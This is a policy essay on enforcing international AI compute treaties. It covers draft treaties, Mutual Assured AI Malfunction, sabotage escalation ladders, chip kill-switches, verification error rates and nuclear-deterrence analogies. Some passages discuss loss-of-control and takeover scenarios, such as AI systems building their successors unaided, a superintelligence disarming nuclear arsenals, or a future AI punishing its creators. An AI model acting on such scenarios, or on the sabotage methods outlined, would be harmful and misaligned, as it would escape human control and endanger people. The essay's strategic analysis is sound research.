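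In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has nearly the same limits and enforcement rules as the agreement by Scher and colleagues. Under both drafts, an accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the governing council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, demand that the country give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

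Both drafts let any member take Protective Actions on its own, without waiting for the council, if it has "credible evidence" that someone is working towards superintelligence. Except in emergencies, it should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publicly explain its target and what would make it stop, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. The other members promise not to retaliate. Both drafts presume that any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so the attacker does not have to prove intent.

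A country that left the treaty could still be attacked if it later worked towards superintelligence. A departing country would also have to give a year's notice, four times as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

Treaties often leave such threats unstated. Scher and colleagues state theirs because they think deterrence will work better if governments know what would lead to an attack, and because written conditions may prevent abuse. Both drafts describe the creation of one superintelligence outside the treaty as "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange". This comparison explains why the drafts allow force despite its risks, and anyone who thinks it exaggerated has much less reason to accept those risks. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June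 2025 attacks on Iran, though they acknowledge that precedents show only that governments can take such actions, not that they will work.

### Sabotage without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival powers can restrain each other without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They reason that one country's bid for AI dominance would endanger its rivals whether it succeeded or lost control of the AI. Those rivals are therefore likely to sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage should discourage governments from starting one.

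The threatened responses become more serious in steps:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training data or the model, so that the finished system disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks disable cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres or their power supply.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

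Hendrycks and colleagues think the fourth step is probably unnecessary because the earlier ones would work. They also doubt that a government could protect its project. Building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss voluntary pauses because armed forces want the abilities that a pause would forbid. They expect governments to break any treaty that lacks verification and the threat of force. But MAIM has no agreed limit like 10^24 operations, so each government decides for itself which foreign projects are too dangerous, and a country would have to satisfy its most suspicious rival. To reduce the danger of misunderstanding, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments agree on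 the order of escalation, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish ordinary AI services from dangerous projects.

### When fear might be enough

Katzke and Futerman think forceful enforcement would be largely unnecessary if leaders understood the dangers of an AI race. The leading country might be attacked, lose control of its AI, or see a few people use it to take over the government. Leaders who understood these dangers would prefer that nobody raced, and would race only if they feared the other side was doing so.

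They illustrate this with a simple game. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the other country holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A government therefore does better by holding back when p is above one in nine, or about 11%. Imperfect inspections would be enough if they kept each side reasonably confident in the other.

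The result depends on the value of winning. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, a government would do better to race no matter what its rival did. Katzke and Futerman argue that 12 is unrealistic because a race is so dangerous, but a leader who doubts those dangers will disagree. Trump's wish to preserve the American lead suggests that the shared fear their argument relies on does not yet exist.

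Their proposal does not remove the threat of war either. They expect that a country building superintelligence would probably come into conflict with its rivals, and write that this prospect "may be enforcement enough". They also warn that a rival might try to stop an American project with a limited attack, using cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons.

### Chips that enforce the limits themselves

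A government could also stop a violation without attacking if it could disable the chips remotely. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install shut-off switches in each other's large clusters. Manufacturers could instead build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their approval, and if a country left the treaty, the others would stop renewing. The draft allows such devices as part of verification but does not require either country to give the other a switch. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches as a way to make MAIM more stable.

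Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips able to resist secret tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. They think retrofitting existing chips could take another one to two years, if governments already knew where the chips were. The estimate also assumes that a state caught tampering would face major consequences, so the hardware would still need some other form of enforcement.

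### Nuclear-armed rivals and weaker states

The draft treaties apply the same enforcement rules to every country, but in practice the rules would work very differently from one country to another. The council proposed by Scher and colleagues starts with only two members, the United States and China, and can act only if both agree. Either could therefore block a finding that it had broken the agreement, or a challenge inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence and decide alone whether to attack a nuclear-armed state. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* avoids this deadlock by giving its council 15 members and deciding most questions by majority. A majority could rule against the United States or China, but it would have no more power than the two-member council to make either comply.

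The United States and China could put much more pressure on a weaker country than on each other. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to any country outside the treaty, while countries that joined could keep using chips under supervision. Scher and colleagues expect these terms, together with American and Chinese influence, to lead nearly every other country to join.

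| Proposal | Pressure on a nuclear-armed rival | Pressure on weaker states and armed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's article | An airstrike, even under threat of nuclear retaliation | An airstrike |
| The two draft treaties | Sanctions, then sabotage or attack by any member that sees a threat | The same, plus the loss of chip supplies for countries that stay out |
| MAIM | Sabotage, with airstrikes held in reserve | Export controls and chip tracking, because such actors may not respond to threats |
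| Katzke and Futerman | Inspections and the fear of a war | Little is proposed, since few countries could build superintelligence |
| Shut-off switches | The other power disables the chips | Works only on chips that contain the switch |

### Force and the UN Charter

The UN Charter forbids using or threatening force, with two main exceptions. One is force authorised by the Security Council. Any of the Council's five permanent members could veto an attack on itself, but the Council could authorise an attack on a weaker state if none of the five vetoed it.

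The other exception is self-defence, which Article 51 allows "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI model is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept force against a danger that might develop later. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter.

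Both draft treaties nevertheless rely on Article 51, on the grounds that the speed and scale of the danger may require governments to act first. This is the drafters' own reading, and according to the annotations published with the book, its authors are "not well-versed in international law". A new treaty could not settle the matter, because the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. Members might consent in advance to attacks on their own data centres, though lawyers dispute whether that consent would still count if the government later objected. A country that never joined would not have consented, and could claim a right to defend itself against an airstrike.

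The law on the milder steps in MAIM is less clear. Secretly slowing a training run may not count as force, although it could violate the other country's sovereignty. A cyberattack that physically destroys equipment, as Stuxnet did, is more likely to count as force. Shut-off switches raise the fewest legal problems, if the country whose chips they disable had agreed to that use.

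## Where the nuclear record applies to AI compute treaties

The threats behind an AI compute treaty would be mostly non-nuclear, such as sanctions, sabotage and airstrikes. The nuclear record applies to them only where they share the features that made nuclear threats work or fail. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ. One useful comparison is with the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and a treaty that preserved one country's lead in AI could fail for the same reason.

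NIPP, an American defence think tank, argues that arms control was never designed for a general-purpose technology like AI, where the real competition is over chips, factories, talent and energy. This objection applies less to a compute treaty, which caps one of those inputs. But a country that gave up large training runs would lose far more than a weapon, so it would take a stronger threat to make that country comply.

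### Not starting and stopping

A threat to enforce a compute treaty is deterrence when the target country has no large training run under way, but compellence when it has already started one. A threat meant to prevent a nuclear attack is always deterrence, and the opponent can comply by doing nothing, without visibly giving way.

A new compute treaty would require countries already training large models to stop, and any that cheated later would have to back down publicly. The more relevant record is therefore that of threats meant to compel a country to change course, which is harder than deterring it from acting. Downes and Glaser think such threats plausibly worked three times in ten. Threats to enforce the treaty would therefore be weaker than threats to deter a nuclear attack, at least until countries got used to the limits.

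### How visible a breach would be

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM's threats of sabotage with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is a distinct event, and the victim can usually see it coming and tell who launched it. AI projects advance gradually, so a government could keep taking small steps without giving its rival an obvious moment to act.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend MAIM and would draw the line at large numbers of AI systems designing their successors without human help. They argue that a vague line can still deter. Their example is that American generals have said a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the US power grid to test the limit. The example is weak, because rivals may not have wanted to attack the grid in peacetime anyway.

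MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this line is too close to the danger. Once AI systems do all the research, they might produce a decisive weapon within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months or years. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in data centres. The draft treaties' cap of 10^24 operations is a similarly early line.

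A breach of the cap would still be harder to see than a missile launch. Ten thousand chips as fast as those in the draft treaties could perform 10^24 operations in little more than a day, while an accused government would have 36 hours just to acknowledge a complaint. Crossing the cap would not be a disaster in itself, since DeepSeek's V3 already exceeds it. A low cap therefore leaves some time to respond if somebody notices the breach.

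The cap could also fail to limit how capable or harmful AI systems become. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, points to DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American officials in January 2025 because better algorithms had made up for less hardware. In the 1980s, inspectors enforcing a ban on intermediate-range missiles could measure neutrons to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that no comparable measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm.

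### What a flagged site would prove

Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 sites, 10 of which break the cap. They catch 9 of the 10 but wrongly flag 5% of the other 990, or about 50 sites, so only about 15% of the flagged sites are violators. A government that bombed every flagged site would destroy five or six compliant sites for every violator.

Further checks help a great deal. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes combining digital records with physical inspections and interviews with staff. If each check has the same error rates as the first, and a site counts as a violator only after failing all of them, the results are:

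| Checks failed | Violators flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Share of flagged sites that are violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Two | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| Three | 7.3 | 0.1 | 98% |

Using three checks lets almost three of the ten violators escape. The table also assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes, but a site running a large, legal job might look suspicious in both its power use and its network traffic. If the second check cleared only half of the innocent sites, the share of violators among flagged sites would rise from 15% to only 25%. Interviews would probably add more than another electronic measurement because they are less likely to make the same mistakes as the other checks. NORAD wanted both satellites and radars for the same reason.

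A flag is also weaker evidence of a violation when cheating is rare, so if most countries obeyed the treaty, most flags would be false alarms. If only one site in 1,000 broke the cap, fewer than 2% of the sites flagged by a single check would be violators.

Treaty inspectors would usually have more time than the officers who dealt with nuclear false alarms. They could spend days questioning staff, whereas a president might have less than ten minutes. This makes a treaty threat safer than a nuclear one, unless governments are too frightened to wait. In the scenario Arnold describes, each government thinks its rival will attack as soon as it sees signs of superintelligence, so each has a reason to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair reason to prefer MAIM to an unrestrained race,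 but it doesn't address the risk of attacking the wrong site.

The checks also require cooperation from the country being checked. In *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article, Daley (2026) recalls the failed attempt in 1963 to ban all nuclear tests. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political rather than scientific judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

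Daley expects a similar dispute over AI, and expects AI to make it worse. Records that show whether a laboratory has kept to the cap may also reveal how often it runs experiments or how quickly its country could mobilise computing power. Better analysis with AI helps inspectors spy as well as detect violations. The inspected country therefore releases less, doubts about its compliance grow, and opponents of the treaty demand more intrusive checks. Daley suggests designing monitoring so that the inspected country can verify exactly what inspectors collected, but nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile state.

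### Preventing the harm or punishing it

A threat of nuclear retaliation can be hard to believe because retaliation punishes an attack without undoing it. A threat to enforce an AI compute treaty through sabotage is more believable, because sabotage could stop the dangerous project, which gives the country making the threat a practical reason to carry it out.

But sabotage may not be frightening enough. A commentary by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, points out that a country loses its AI project whether it gives way or suffers the attack. Giving way therefore saves it little. Suppose a government values superintelligence at V, the project costs C, and sabotage has a chance s of stopping it for good. The government goes ahead if

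(1 − s) × V > C

With V = 1,000 and C = 10, sabotage deters only if it is more than 99% likely to succeed. In the earlier example of a nuclear attack, a 1% chance of retaliation was enough. The thresholds differ because retaliation would inflict a loss far greater than the prize, while sabotage mostly takes the prize away.

No known form of sabotage comes close to 99%. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet left most of Iran's centrifuges working, and that developers can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy. In tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. MIRI's analyst had never seen a game in which sabotage stopped AI development altogether, though he admits the sample is small.

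A threat of further punishment would lower the chance of successful sabotage needed to deter a government. If a government whose project was stopped also suffered a loss of 500, a 66% chance would be enough. MIRI expects that MAIM would need such punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and considers this much more likely to escalate.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. A rival that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, and may choose less alarming research methods. If the rival ignores repeated warnings, other governments learn how determined it is. Despite these benefits, a government that valued superintelligence at 100 times the cost of the project would still go ahead.

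Leaders might value it much less if they thought it could escape their control. With V = 20, a 50% chance of successful sabotage would be enough. How well a treaty threat works therefore depends heavily on whether leaders believe the warnings that motivated the treaty.

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes that governments publicly agree that anyone who breaks an AI agreement should lose more than they gained. A future superintelligence that had learned of this might then punish its creators for breaking the agreement, or refuse to reward them. This works only if the AI cares about the agreement, and Manheim argues that building one that didn't would be even more foolish.

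### Whether a breach can be undone

A government caught early in a forbidden training run can switch off the chips and delete the unfinished model before it hurts anyone, whereas no one can undo a nuclear explosion. Other countries can therefore start with a complaint or an inspection, which makes threats to enforce the treaty easier to carry out and less dangerous.

That advantage ends once somebody copies the finished model, because destroying the original data centre would not destroy the copies. Daley writes that monitoring which detects a training run only after this point "provides information, not a warning". He proposes checking training while it happens and agreeing the penalties in advance. Inspectors face a similar problem with Iran's missing uranium, except that thieves can duplicate a model and need only a computer network to move it.

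### Whether both sides fear the same thing

Every government understands what a nuclear attack would do. Hatz finds that many scholars see no similar agreement about AI, partly because there has been no equivalent of Hiroshima. One work Hatz reviews argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

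A threat is more credible if the government making it believes its survival is at stake. The target is less likely to give way if it believes its own survival depends on the project. A threat to enforce a treaty therefore works best when both governments fear superintelligence itself, and worst when each mainly fears that the other will get it first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a mathematical version of this contrast. In a nuclear standoff, let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the opponent, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of the attack. Striking pays only if the value of winning exceeds

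(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

With D = 1,000, I = 10 and a 50% chance of disarming the opponent (π = 0.5), victory must be worth at least 1,020 to justify a nuclear first strike. If that chance falls to 10%, the figure rises to 9,100. Waiting is safe in the nuclear case because each side can retaliate. In the paper's model of a race to build AI with human-level abilities, waiting is not safe for either side, because the loser is completely dominated and cannot retaliate. Even a shared danger then does little to restrain them.

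That result depends on the winner being able to defeat a nuclear arsenal, which is far from certain. Delaney's review of the MAIM debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, sets out the case that even an early superintelligence would struggle to do so. Governments can keep nuclear command systems off computer networks, and an attack that disabled most of an arsenal might still leave dozens of warheads. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) expresses less confidence that old weapons could keep up. The first of a new class of American missile submarines, begun in 2020, is not due until 2031, and even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade.

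*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason to doubt confident answers either way. But governments will act on their beliefs, and a government that trusts its nuclear arsenal to survive has much less reason to attack a foreign data centre.

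### Whether a strike on a data centre would lead to nuclear war

Nuclear-armed states have repeatedly suffered conventional attacks without replying with nuclear weapons, which is the strongest evidence that a strike on a data centre need not lead to a nuclear exchange. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, Argentina seized the Falklands from Britain in 1982, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel in 1991. More recently, India bombed Pakistani air bases, Ukraine struck Russia's nuclear bombers, and Iran fired missiles at Israel. A strike on a remote data centre could kill fewer people than any of these conflicts did and leave the target state's nuclear forces untouched.

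Nuclear retaliation would also not restore the data centre. If the attacker had nuclear weapons, retaliating could lead to the destruction of the target's own cities. China and the United States both have this reason for restraint, which Britain lacked in 1982 because Argentina had no nuclear weapons.

The counter-argument is that none of these attacks clearly threatened anything the target saw as decisive for its future. Russia could lose bombers and still have its nuclear-armed submarines. Britain would have remained secure without the Falklands. Israel in 1973 comes closest to an exception, and it reportedly sent nuclear signals to Washington. A government that believed the next century depended on its largest AI project might respond very differently to losing it.

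There are also only nine episodes, even counting the border fighting between China and the Soviet Union in 1969 and between India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2019. None led to a nuclear reply, but at the usual 5% significance level, that rules out only a chance of nuclear reply above about 28% per episode. The attacker was nuclear-armed in just four of the nine, as it would be if China or the United States attacked the other.

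The attacker's choice of weapon could matter as much as its choice of target. China's long-range missiles, such as the DF-41, normally carry nuclear warheads. American officers who saw one heading for a data centre in Texas could not be sure its warhead was conventional, and they would have only minutes to decide how to respond. A cyberattack avoids that danger, but Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

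The target could try to strengthen that fear. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if a foreign government attacks its AI infrastructure, and describes the lack of such a policy as a significant gap. If both sides make such threats, an attack meant to enforce a treaty could trigger the punishment promised for aggression.

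Hendrycks and Khoja think it is a mistake to judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. They compare it instead to American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, which were meant to prevent a danger rather than answer an attack. They are right that MAIM doesn't need reliable retaliation. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so we can learn little from its case about attacking China or the United States. They also acknowledge that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it could neither sabotage its rivals' projects nor steal their models.

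Delaney lists possible attacks in order of severity, from hacking and the assassination of researchers to nuclear explosions high above the United States that would wreck electronics across the country. He estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he puts the chance of attacks that delay American AI by at least six months at 60%, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60%. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works. These are one researcher's judgements, but he takes MAIM seriously and still thinks it will probably fail.

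Losing a data centre would be more alarming if the attacker were racing ahead with its own AI. The target might then use nuclear weapons against the attacker's data centres to avoid falling behind permanently. A treaty reduces this danger if the target can see that the attacker is keeping to the same cap. MAIM offers less reassurance because under it a government can sabotage a rival's project while continuing its own.

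### The promise that goes with the threat

The threat "stop or we will attack" works only if the target believes that stopping will keep it safe. Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba helped Khrushchev back down in 1962. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might offer a similar assurance about AI by showing that it would not use an overwhelming lead to threaten other countries' survival.

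Promises of this kind are hard to believe because the lead would change the government's incentives. Suppose Washington would lose 100 units of value in reputation by breaking the promise but gain 1,000 from a decisive advantage over China. A government that planned to exploit the advantage would make the promise anyway and break it later. Even a sincere government could change its mind or lose an election. Nuclear promises have these problems too, but a superpower that broke one could still expect its rival to be able to retaliate.

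Patell and Guest therefore also consider measures that would make an attack on another country's survival difficult or impossible, such as writing respect for foreign sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI model's behaviour. They think reassurance is very difficult if a rival is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power, but easier if the rival doubts that such power is possible or expects to catch up. Some reassurance may then be enough to keep the rival from starting a war.

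A compute treaty has an advantage here because its members promise not to build the overwhelming power in the first place, and inspectors can check now whether they are keeping that promise. This is less reassuring to a country that has much less computing power than its rivals and fears they will leave the treaty together.

Some researchers would rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threatening preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making American AI systems harder to disrupt and preparing defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. This strategy borrows from second-strike capability, which made waiting safer during the Cold War.

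Resilience could calm a crisis, but a data centre that can survive an enemy's first attack can also survive sabotage meant to enforce a treaty. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might therefore want data centres with deliberately imperfect computer security. Few governments would welcome that, since the same weaknesses would let criminals and spies steal the models.
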